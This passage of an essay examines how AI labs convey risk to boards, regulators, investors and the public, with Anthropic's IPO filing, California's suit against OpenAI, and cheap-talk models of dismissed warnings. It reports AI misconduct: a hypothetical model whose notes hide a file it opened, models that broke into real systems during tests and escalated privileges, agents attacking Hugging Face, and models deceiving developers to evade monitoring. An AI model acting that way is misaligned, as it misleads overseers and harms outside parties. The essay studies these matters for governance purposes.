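At Anthropic, by contrast, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own the company's stock. When it filed to go public in October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters that go to shareholders.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is one of the founders, so directors who fell out with him would face someone who, with his co-founders, wins most shareholder votes. But the same arrangement makes it harder for outside investors to punish him for delaying a model. Whether it makes the company safer depends heavily on whether the founders or the investors are more willing to wait. The trust matters most if the founders become less cautious than the investors, and the trustees would then need information that didn't come from the founders.

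Stelling and colleagues evaluated the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. Under that version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. They made the decision, then shared it with the board and the trust before deployment. The trust also received the safeguards report and feedback from inside and outside the company. This was better than a summary because trustees could read a colleague's objection in her own words. But the executives had already decided by then, so trustees who agreed with the objection would have had to reopen the decision.

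Anthropic has since replaced that version. The trust can now request outside reviews, so the trustees can get an account that executives didn't write, though they still need some reason to request a review.

The 2025 policy let staff report violations of it anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A report could go to the directors if it concerned that officer's own conduct. This would help someone who discovered that the company had skipped a required test. The researcher with 12 strange runs would have trouble using it, because nobody has broken a rule and she disagrees with a judgement that the officer may have helped make.

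### What 12 companies promise

In their December 2025 evaluation, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored each framework on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0 percent on a criterion it didn't mention, 10 percent for barely mentioning it, 50 percent for a moderate treatment with important gaps and 100 percent for an exemplary one. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and averaged the scores within four equally weighted areas. One researcher scored the governance area first, and two others reviewed all the scores.

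Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. On governance, the median was 20 percent and Anthropic scored highest, at 49 percent. A company that matched the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75 percent, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use elsewhere. The table gives Stelling and colleagues' scores on the criteria that most affect what a board hears.

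| What the framework provides | OpenAI | Anthropic | All 12 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can challenge management's decisions | 50% | 25% | Seven scored 10% or less |
| Risk reports to senior management and the board | 75% | 75% | Scores ran from 0% to 75% |
| A board committee that oversees risk | 90% | 25% | Nine scored 10% or less |
| A further oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | Ten scored 0% |
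| Protected ways for staff to speak up | 25% | 90% | Four scored 75% or more |

Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less on risk culture, meaning how far attention to risk is part of everyday work. NVIDIA scored highest, with 75 percent, for interviewing its engineering teams about early warning signs and running regular safety drills. Anthropic scored 50 percent, mainly for compulsory information security training, which wouldn't help anyone interpret an unusual log.

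These scores measure what companies wrote down, which the researchers acknowledge can be far from what companies do. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the evaluation results it had promised to share. The researchers also checked whether a process existed, not whether it worked well. A company could score 75 percent for reporting to its board even if its chief executive misled the directors, as OpenAI's directors believed theirs was doing in 2023. The researchers also disclose a possible conflict of interest, since SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

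The low scores are still informative, because an employee can't quote a good practice to her manager as a promise unless the company has written it down. All 12 companies scored zero on one criterion because none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. A director who reads an outside evaluation therefore can't assume that the company didn't interfere with it.

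### Auditors for the board

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits that would cover how a company makes safety decisions as well as how its models behave. Auditors would see governance records and interview staff. The board would get the full report, though the public version might be redacted. An auditor who had read the activity log could tell the directors about the 12 runs without first asking an executive how to describe them.

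Such a report might have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023. They could have used it to check Sutskever's second-hand claims before acting, and then to show staff some evidence without relying on Murati to support them in public. But it might not have settled whether Altman had lied. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and think the top two aren't yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. Today's best audits reach the first level, at which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them.

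The company usually pays for an audit and can influence its timing and scope. Brundage and colleagues want rules to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. A board could also hire the auditor itself and read the report before management does. It could do the same with the four organisations that OpenAI invited in November to assess its models from inside. Notes from their discussions with employees could be especially useful to the Safety and Security Committee, if employees know who will read them.

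## What labs tell regulators, investors and the public

Senators, investors and customers depend even more than directors on a lab's own account of its models because, unlike a director, they mostly can't ask for the log when they suspect that a summary leaves something out. But they can penalize the lab for what it tells them. Legislators can vote for licensing, investors can refuse to buy shares, and an attorney general can sue.

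The law also treats statements to these audiences differently. Prosecutors can charge a witness who knowingly lies to Congress. A company going public is liable to buyers of its shares for false statements in its registration document and for omitting important facts, even if it didn't mean to mislead anyone. A chief executive's essay carries less legal risk because much of it is opinion and prediction.

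Under these rules, a company would rather give investors too many warnings than too few. Shareholders could sue over a danger left out of a prospectus, while a warning that never comes true does the company almost no harm, so lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of. In a sales pitch, though, a warning may lose a customer. The Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't vouch for the prospectus, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Commission hasn't "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

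### The same risk in front of different audiences

When Sam Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, he accepted a milder framing of his concerns when a senator offered one, though he didn't mislead anyone. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an old blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind, and Altman talked about jobs. Altman said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" only after Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that he still hadn't told the senators his worst fear.

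At the same hearing, Altman proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

Anthropic's messages can be compared more closely, because it addressed the public, Congress and investors within a few months. On 1 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its filing to go public. Three days later, as the online essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out, its research institute called for the option of a pause in AI development. In October *Politico* published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described the bill's contents in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

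| Date | Speaker and audience | What the audience heard |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Altman to senators | The industry could do significant harm; the government should license the most capable models |
| 24 May 2023 | Altman to reporters in London | OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act, but would leave Europe if it couldn't |
| 30 May 2023 | Altman and others in a public statement | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority |
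| 8 May 2025 | Altman to senators | Requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" |
| 10 June 2025 | Altman on his blog | Safety problems still need solving, "technically and societally" |
| 4 June 2026 | Anthropic to the public | The world should keep the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI |
| September 2026 | Amodei to the public | A swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months |
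| By 16 October 2026 | Anthropic to Congress, in private | The government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic to investors | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei to the public | Anthropic is delaying its next model by at least six weeks |

### A change of mind or a change of audience

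Altman spoke to senators both times, so a different kind of audience can't easily explain why he dropped his call for licensing. But the senators were different, and Democrats ran the first hearing, while a Republican chaired the second under a president who wanted fewer rules for AI. Altman might have told each committee what it hoped to hear.

His other statements suggest that his position had changed. He had already raised concerns about regulatory overreach in a podcast interview in May 2024, six months before the election. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for federal rules that would override state ones. When someone gives several audiences the same new message, a change of position is the simpler explanation. We can't tell from these statements whether he had learned something about regulation or about what OpenAI could gain from having less of it.

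The statements of May 2023 came within two weeks of each other, so a change of mind is unlikely. Altman wanted the United States to create a licensing agency, and he worried about a European law that would soon pass. He withdrew his threat to leave Europe two days after making it. In June, *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to weaken parts of the same law. One can consistently favour licensing for the most powerful systems and think the European draft was badly designed, but it is also easier to support regulation before its terms are written.

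Amodei's September essay gave the public a scenario and a deadline. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that Anthropic's October filing warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". This warning is alarming, but it does not say when this might happen. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, compares this estimate with the filing's much vaguer statement that the concern exists even "within our organization".

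Anthropic probably did not change its mind between the two versions. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), the warning was already in the prospectus by late September, so the company had both versions ready in the same month. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company, and complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice.

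Investors would have learned less than Amodei's readers about how soon he expected a catastrophe, but more about what had already gone wrong. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of the company's models had broken into other organisations' real systems during security tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic also admitted that its models might improve faster than its ability to make them safe, and that it relies on those models for a growing share of its safety research. Given these disclosures, it would be unfair to accuse the company of hiding its problems.

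The filing also describes danger in financial terms, much as the ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study had to. Ortutay quotes a passage in which inadequate safety measures lead to incidents, regulation or a damaged reputation, any of which "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about the risks to everybody else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The objection applies better to securities law than to Anthropic, since the law requires companies to disclose risks to the investment.

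The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus didn't put investors off. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), and the price rose 17 percent on the first day. Buyers may have skimmed the warnings as boilerplate, or reasoned that extinction would make every other investment worthless too. So shareholders are a poor audience for warnings about this risk, since they would punish a company much more for a six-month delay than for a small chance of extinction.

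The messages to investors and the public are hardest to reconcile on the question of delay. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as saying that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own, though it would let outside evaluators in. Five weeks later, while its shares were on sale, Anthropic announced a delay on its own. It may have changed its mind in November, or it may have avoided promising investors an expensive delay until it had decided. Dated internal plans for the training run would show which.

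The leaked bill proposes remedies, so it isn't direct evidence of what Anthropic believes about the danger. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would have let evaluators work without a licence and overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording on state laws wasn't precise enough and promised to rewrite it. A company that expects a catastrophe within a year might still circulate a weak bill because it thinks a strong one would fail. If congressional staff persuaded Anthropic to weaken a stronger first draft, their influence would explain the difference. A first draft as weak as the leaked bill would need more explanation from the company.

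Critics had made similar complaints before. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post, accuses Anthropic of opposing independent agencies and enforcement before harm occurs while appearing to support strong oversight. But Anthropic made some of its objections in a public letter in 2024 about an earlier California bill, and the following year it endorsed SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. Lobbying openly for a weaker law is a disagreement about policy, but the leaked bill is more awkward because the public wasn't supposed to see it.

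### Are the warnings themselves a sales pitch?

Labs also face the opposite accusation, that they exaggerate the danger. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes the long-standing charge that Anthropic practises "doom marketing", advertising its products as so capable that they're dangerous. Customers who hear such warnings may well conclude that a model is capable enough for ordinary business tasks.

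A second version of the charge is that labs call for regulation to protect themselves from competition, since licences and compulsory tests cost a rich company relatively little and could shut out smaller rivals. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this accusation against Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis in October 2023. Altman had told senators that the rules should spare small companies and open-source projects, which weakens the charge somewhat. By 2025 he was arguing against requiring approval before release, which would be odd if he had supported licensing to protect OpenAI. But he might have changed his position because he could no longer get licensing on terms he liked.

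The State of AI, a small news site, argues that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" until its officers had to sign a statement about it. They have now signed one, in a prospectus. But lawyers recommend pessimism in a prospectus because excessive warnings protect the company, so the statement isn't a reliable test of the officers' sincerity.

Better evidence comes from people who lose something by giving the warning. Jacob Coxon gave up unvested equity when he left Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio has no frontier model to sell. Their agreement with Amodei makes it unlikely that marketing departments invented the danger, though an executive could still inflate a particular estimate. The charge of hype also conflicts with Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic hides the risk of extinction from investors, since it can hardly be exaggerating that risk to impress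 them. It could still exaggerate the risk to customers and legislators while playing it down to shareholders.

Prosecutors can quote a lab's public warnings against it, a risk that the marketing theory leaves out. In its suit against OpenAI, California cites the company's nearly ten years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that it knew the danger. The California Attorney General also quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of an irreversible loss of control. Cautious lawyers might therefore advise labs to have their staff write fewer letters about such risks.

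### California's case against OpenAI

In a complaint filed on 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general objects to OpenAI's assurances that it used appropriate safeguards throughout development, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in secure environments they couldn't break out of. Nobody is suing the company for telling the public that AI could be dangerous. The state says the assurances were misleading because OpenAI removed safeguards during testing, broke its own internal policies and carried on despite evidence that its defences were too weak, including the signs before the Hugging Face attack.

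Some of those assurances could be true but misleading. OpenAI's monitors covered much of its work, but not the evaluations in which the attack began. A reader who is told about "robust monitoring" would naturally assume it covered the most dangerous tests.

The suit rests on two old, general laws. The first is California's ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, under which the state doesn't normally have to prove that a company intended to deceive, only that its statements were likely to mislead people. That removes the main difficulty in telling sensegiving from deception, which is that outsiders can't see what the speaker knew. OpenAI could still argue that words such as "robust" are too vague to be true or false. The second law concerns public nuisances, and the state argues that OpenAI became one by putting critical infrastructure and the public at risk. *California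 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state is also asking for civil penalties.

OpenAI objected that the state had singled it out. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including publishing technical and independent reports, and had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. But the state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A court can check this more easily than most of the dispute, by comparing the subpoenas with what OpenAI sent.

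The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The complaint describes these as over 80 losses of control during testing, which OpenAI admitted to his office. They may not all resemble the Hugging Face attack, but Bonta's wording, an example of sensegiving by a state official, makes it easy to assume that they do.

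The case is still only a complaint in San Francisco Superior Court, and no judge has ruled on its claims. Other states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's attorney general alleges that OpenAI and Altman ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company while assuring users that the product was safe.

### Exxon and Boeing

Two older cases show what outsiders can establish once they have a company's internal records. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared the temperature forecasts that the oil company's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 with what happened. Between 63 and 83 percent of the forecasts proved accurate, depending on the method. On average, they predicted 0.2°C of warming per decade, and they were about as accurate as those of academic and government researchers. In 1999 ExxonMobil's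 chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed such projections as based on "completely unproven climate models" or "sheer speculation".

An earlier paper by Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared what ExxonMobil said to different audiences. About 80 percent of the company's internal documents that took a position, and 83 percent of its scientists' published papers, acknowledged that people were warming the climate. Only 12 percent of its newspaper advertorials did, while 81 percent expressed doubt. ExxonMobil objected that the study mixed up Exxon with Mobil, which had placed many of the advertorials before the two merged.

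The comparison with AI fails mainly because Exxon's executives cast doubt on a danger their scientists had measured, whereas the heads of AI labs announce a danger that nobody can measure yet. Researchers could check Exxon's forecasts against recorded temperatures, but they have nothing to check a 10 to 25 percent chance of extinction against. Even a complete set of Amodei's private emails might show only whether he gave everyone the same number. And if some labs do exaggerate, they are overstating the danger, while Exxon understated it.

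Exxon's history also shows that saying different things to different people isn't automatically fraud. In 2019 a New York judge ruled that the state had failed to prove that ExxonMobil misled investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules. The ruling didn't cover what the company told the public about climate science.

Boeing's conduct is closer to what California alleges, because Boeing reassured a regulator about one system. The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down. Boeing first told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In November 2016 one of Boeing's chief technical pilots found in a simulator that it now also worked at much lower speeds, and told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing later admitted that its technical pilots hadn't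 corrected the description. The FAA group responsible for training left MCAS out of its report, and pilots' manuals didn't mention it. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

Boeing had a commercial reason to keep pilot training to a minimum. A congressional investigation found that it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if pilots needed simulator sessions. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Most of that was compensation for airlines, and the criminal penalty was $243.6 million. A jury acquitted the pilot who sent the message. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that, after the first crash, it had misled investors about the plane's safety. It neither admitted nor denied the charges.

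The comparison is useful mainly for the word "unknowingly". The pilot's statement to the FAA seems to have been true when he first made it, and became false when engineers changed the software. A lab's assurance about its sandbox could likewise go out of date when an agent finds a hole. If the people who see the hole never tell those who write the public statements, the company may keep misleading people without anyone deciding to.

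But Boeing's engineers had designed MCAS and knew what it did, whereas nobody at a lab could describe a model as completely. The FAA also had to approve the MAX before airlines could fly it, so Boeing had to submit information to the regulator it deceived. American law requires no such approval for a frontier model.

### What labs now have to report

California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessments and any use of outside evaluators. They must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from using models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million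 per violation, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. A developer can redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe the kind of information it removed.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for developers of those that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. These developers have to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets out the details. Companies that sign it have to send the office a safety report before they put a model on the market, and make a first report of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The public sees much less of this information than the regulator does. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of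 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information.

Fixed formats limit framing because people notice when a company leaves a heading blank, but the company still chooses what to write under each heading. In the hypothetical case where a model's notes left out a file it had opened in 12 of 300 runs, the lab could truthfully report that the notes matched the activity log 96 percent of the time, and readers would need to know why the other 4 percent mattered to recognize the problem.

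Companies can also dispute whether the form applies. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents were in a hacking test, which isn't quite the same as a test designed to elicit deception of OpenAI, so a company could reasonably argue either way about whether the clause applies. The European duties raise a similar question about experimental models that a developer has never sold.

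British annual reports show that requiring companies to disclose risks can produce little specific information. The law makes companies describe their principal risks, and official guidance asks them to be specific. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 reports by listed companies. The share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025, but only 4.3 percent of the 2025 reports had risk disclosures that mostly described a specific mechanism and what the company was doing about it. Only seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed an actual harm. The classifier's finer judgements are uncertain because a single person checked a sample of them, but the gap between 41.2 and 4.3 percent is too large for classification errors to explain.

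When companies choose which risks to discuss, they can also leave some out. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged the risk of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't listed at the time, so the sample left out the two labs that talk about misalignment most. A compulsory list of risks would at least require the other developers to say something about each risk on it.

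Saeri and colleagues base their hope on climate reporting. After Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 percent relative to European competitors. But emissions are much easier to compare than AI labs' safety records, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same at every company. If one lab reported 80 losses of control and another reported five, the second might be safer, or it might have looked less often or defined loss of control more narrowly.

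## When a concern is dismissed because of incentives

Suppose the head of research opens the logs, sees that the model's notes left out the answer file in 12 of 300 runs, and agrees with the safety researcher that the same gap could hide worse behaviour. She could explain the problem to the chief executive as well as the researcher could, but she still approves the release on schedule.

Leaders can understand a warning perfectly well and still gain by not acting on it, because they answer mainly for the company's results. Acting on a warning takes time and money now, while much of the harm from ignoring it may come later and fall on people outside the company.

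Suppose a three-week delay would cost the company $300 million in lost sales, and everyone involved agrees that there is a 1 percent chance it would prevent an accident that does $40 billion of damage. On average the delay prevents $400 million of damage, which is more than it costs. But if the company would only have to pay for a quarter of the damage, the delay saves it just $100 million on average. The leaders already accept all these facts, so a better memo wouldn't change their decision, but a law that made the company pay for all the damage would.

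The head of research would be giving a reasoned rejection if she shared this calculation with the researcher. She is much more likely to say "known issue", because few people want to put in writing that somebody else would bear most of the damage. So a dismissal can sound like an interpretation of the concern even when interpretation played no part in the decision.

One objection is that executives have a strong reason to be cautious, since a real catastrophe would kill them too. But a leader who believes that others will build the technology anyway expects to bear all the disadvantages of a delay and get little safety in return. Smaller accidents can also be expensive, as OpenAI has found since its agents attacked Hugging Face. Leaders therefore have incentives both for and against caution, and which are stronger depends on the size of the possible gains and losses.

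### What a delay puts at risk

The money at stake is easiest to see at Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances to sell shares. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that the company's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter. *Fortune* reported in November that revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, and that the company still made an operating loss of $567 million.

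Its spending promises are much larger. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports $637 billion of computing commitments, which is more than nine years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The contracts include minimum payments however much capacity Anthropic uses. Many of its customers pay by usage and make no multiyear commitment. The five largest supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. If they moved to a rival with a better model, Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments.

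Still, Anthropic can afford a short delay. It had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it raised another $81.3 billion when it went public in November. It could also use the chips freed by a delay in training to serve customers. The financial case against stopping for a year is much stronger than the case against stopping for six weeks.

The same filing shows a less obvious temptation for Anthropic, which loses revenue when it enforces its own rules. Between 5 and 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. Fried adds that some outside experts think much of this was distillation, which means querying a model a huge number of times to train another one. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop distillation, whatever it thinks about safety.

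The founders' own wealth is at stake too. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) puts their combined holdings at about $200 billion, or roughly $29 billion each. They have pledged to give away 80 percent, which would leave each with about $6 billion. The pledge weakens personal greed as a motive, but a founder who plans to give shares to charity still wants them to be worth a lot.

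Labs lose more from each week of delay when they have competitors. Amodei thinks the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that if Chinese developers kept going. A government that values the lead also has a reason not to ask for the delay. Executives can appeal to that reason, as Altman did when he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous.

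### Researchers have interests too

Safety researchers usually own part of the company they are warning. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had options to buy roughly 1.8 billion shares at an average of $2.91 each, and held more than 1.1 billion shares in other equity. The shares sold for $83 each in the listing. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) values the combined holdings of about 5,300 employees at $232 billion. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) puts the average per employee above $40 million.

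Early hires pull that average up. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million, so the typical holding is probably closer to $10 million than to $40 million. Someone with $10 million in shares loses $1 million if a warning lowers the share price by 10 percent.

But an employee who has sold $10 million of shares can also afford to lose her job. In *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo asks whether the listing will prompt staff to leave. Employees may therefore keep quiet until they can sell their equity, and feel freer to speak afterwards.

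Anthropic seems to have worried about this. Before the listing, it asked job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero, according to Fore (2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). Anthropic can't learn much from the answers, because a candidate who cares only about money will give the same answer as one who doesn't.

Safety teams have interests that push towards alarm as well. A team that finds serious problems can ask for more staff and computing power, while one that finds nothing may look unnecessary. A researcher who has warned about a danger for years also has her reputation tied to it. An executive may suspect that a problem she calls "serious" is closer to "moderate", even if she is being honest.

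### Why a leader may not believe an exact number

Economists can work out the consequences of this suspicion precisely. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it, where the two want somewhat different actions. Economists call the messages in such models "cheap talk" because the sender gives up nothing by sending them and the receiver can't check them.

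Let the severity of a problem be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The researcher knows the number and the leader doesn't. The leader wants a response equal to the severity, where 0 means doing nothing and 1 means cancelling the release. The researcher wants a response higher by an amount b. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual response and the one they wanted. Both know this setup, including the value of b.

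If b = 0.1 and the leader believed exact numbers, a researcher who saw a severity of 0.3 would report 0.4. The leader would learn to subtract 0.1, so she would add 0.2, and he would learn to subtract 0.2. The researcher therefore can't report exact numbers honestly and also have the leader believe them.

Vaguer messages can be. Suppose she has two words, "minor" for severities below some point x and "serious" for those above it. When the leader hears "minor", he knows only that the severity is between 0 and x, so his best response is the midpoint, x/2. When he hears "serious", it is (1 + x)/2. He can trust the words only if she never gains by using the wrong one. At a severity of exactly x, therefore, she must not care which word she uses, which means that the response she wants, x + b, lies halfway between his two responses:

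x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2] = ¼ + x/2

x = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the split comes at 0.3, and the leader responds with 0.15 below the split and 0.65 above it. At a severity of 0.3, the researcher wants a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both.

A third word wouldn't help. Dean (2017) derives the general rule in *Cheap Talk*, lecture notes that put the bias on the receiver's side. Applied to this case, the rule makes each range of severities 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.1, the second range would be at least 0.4 long and the third at least 0.8. Together they would be longer than the whole scale. Three words fit if b is 0.05. Once b reaches 0.25, the split falls to 0 and the researcher would call everything serious. The leader then learns nothing and responds with 0.5 to every problem.

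So in the two-word case, a problem of severity 0.95 gets the same response as one of 0.35, because the leader can't tell the researcher's worst warnings from her middling ones. When she has the worse problem, she will feel that he dismissed her, although he heard her correctly and wanted to do what he thought was right.

She loses from this too. Her average loss is about 0.041, and it would be only 0.01 if she could commit to reporting exact severities. The leader's average loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if she said nothing, so two crude words are much better than silence. Both she and the leader would prefer that she honestly report the exact number, but she has no way to make that report credible.

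Even when b is small, they may not communicate. There is always another stable outcome in which the leader ignores whatever she says, so she has no reason to choose her words carefully. A new head of research who inherits that habit from a predecessor might find it hard to break.

The model seriously challenges research on framing because the choice of words has no effect in it. Dean remarks that the sender could use the names of football teams, provided both sides knew what they stood for. "Gap in the monitoring plan" would work no better than "Model hides its reasoning". Advice on issue selling can only help if real leaders differ from the leader in the model, for example because they don't have a settled idea of what each word means.

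The laboratory experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* supported the theory's central prediction that senders convey less as interests diverge, and average payoffs were close to its predictions. But senders consistently revealed more of the truth than the theory predicts. A researcher who works with the same manager for years can also build a record of accurate warnings, which isn't possible in a single round of the game.

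The leader's own preferences matter as much as b, the gap between his preferences and the safety researchers'. He wants the response to match the severity of the problem as he measures it, and he may not count harm to people outside the company. A lab could shrink b by giving its safety researchers more stock, which would make them want less caution. The leader would then believe them more readily, but people outside the company might be no safer.

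### Evidence and costly signals

A researcher can escape some of these limits by attaching a log that shows exactly how severe the problem is. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a line of models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Suppose the leader knows that the researcher has such a log. She will show it to him whenever the problem is worse than he would assume from her silence. He therefore learns to treat silence as a sign of a mild problem, which gives her a reason to show him logs of slightly milder problems too, until she shows him almost all of them.

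This fails if he isn't sure that she has any evidence, since she may be silent because she never ran the test. The log shows that the notes left out the file in 12 runs, but not that the model would leave out something dangerous, and for that he still has only her word. The three weeks of tests that the head of monitoring wanted would let him check more of the dispute.

Messages can also be credible because they are expensive. Suppose that saying "serious" costs the researcher an amount c, measured in the same units as her other losses. Adding this to the calculation moves the split:

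x = ½ − 2b + 2c

With b = 0.25 and c = 0, she could convey nothing. If c is 0.1, the split is at 0.2 and the leader can believe her again, because she wouldn't accept that loss to complain about a trivial problem. When c equals b, the split is at 0.5, where it is most informative.

The penalty for giving a warning can also be too high. With b = 0.1 and c = 0.35, the split reaches 1 and she never warns him. Burris found that people who challenge their managers get lower performance ratings, which is a penalty of this kind. A manager who imposes a small penalty may hear fewer but more believable warnings. If the penalty is large, he will hear none and may think all is well. It would be better to penalize exaggeration, for instance by keeping a record of how each researcher's past warnings turned out.

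### When a whole company looks away

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models people who have some choice about what to believe, unlike those in the cheap-talk model, who believe whatever the evidence supports. They work on a joint project and all see the same news about it, good or bad. While they wait for the outcome, they enjoy hope and suffer dread. After bad news, each of them can accept it and stop putting in effort, or explain it away, stay hopeful and carry on, at the risk of wasting the effort.

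Whether denial spreads depends on how other people's denial affects you. If carrying on is still useful after bad news, your colleagues' optimism makes the truth less grim and easier to face. But if carrying on makes things worse, their optimism adds to the losses you would have to admit were coming, so you are more tempted to deny the truth too. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle, and it can work without anyone persuading anyone else.

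A group can end up in either state, with everyone facing the news or everyone denying it, when

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

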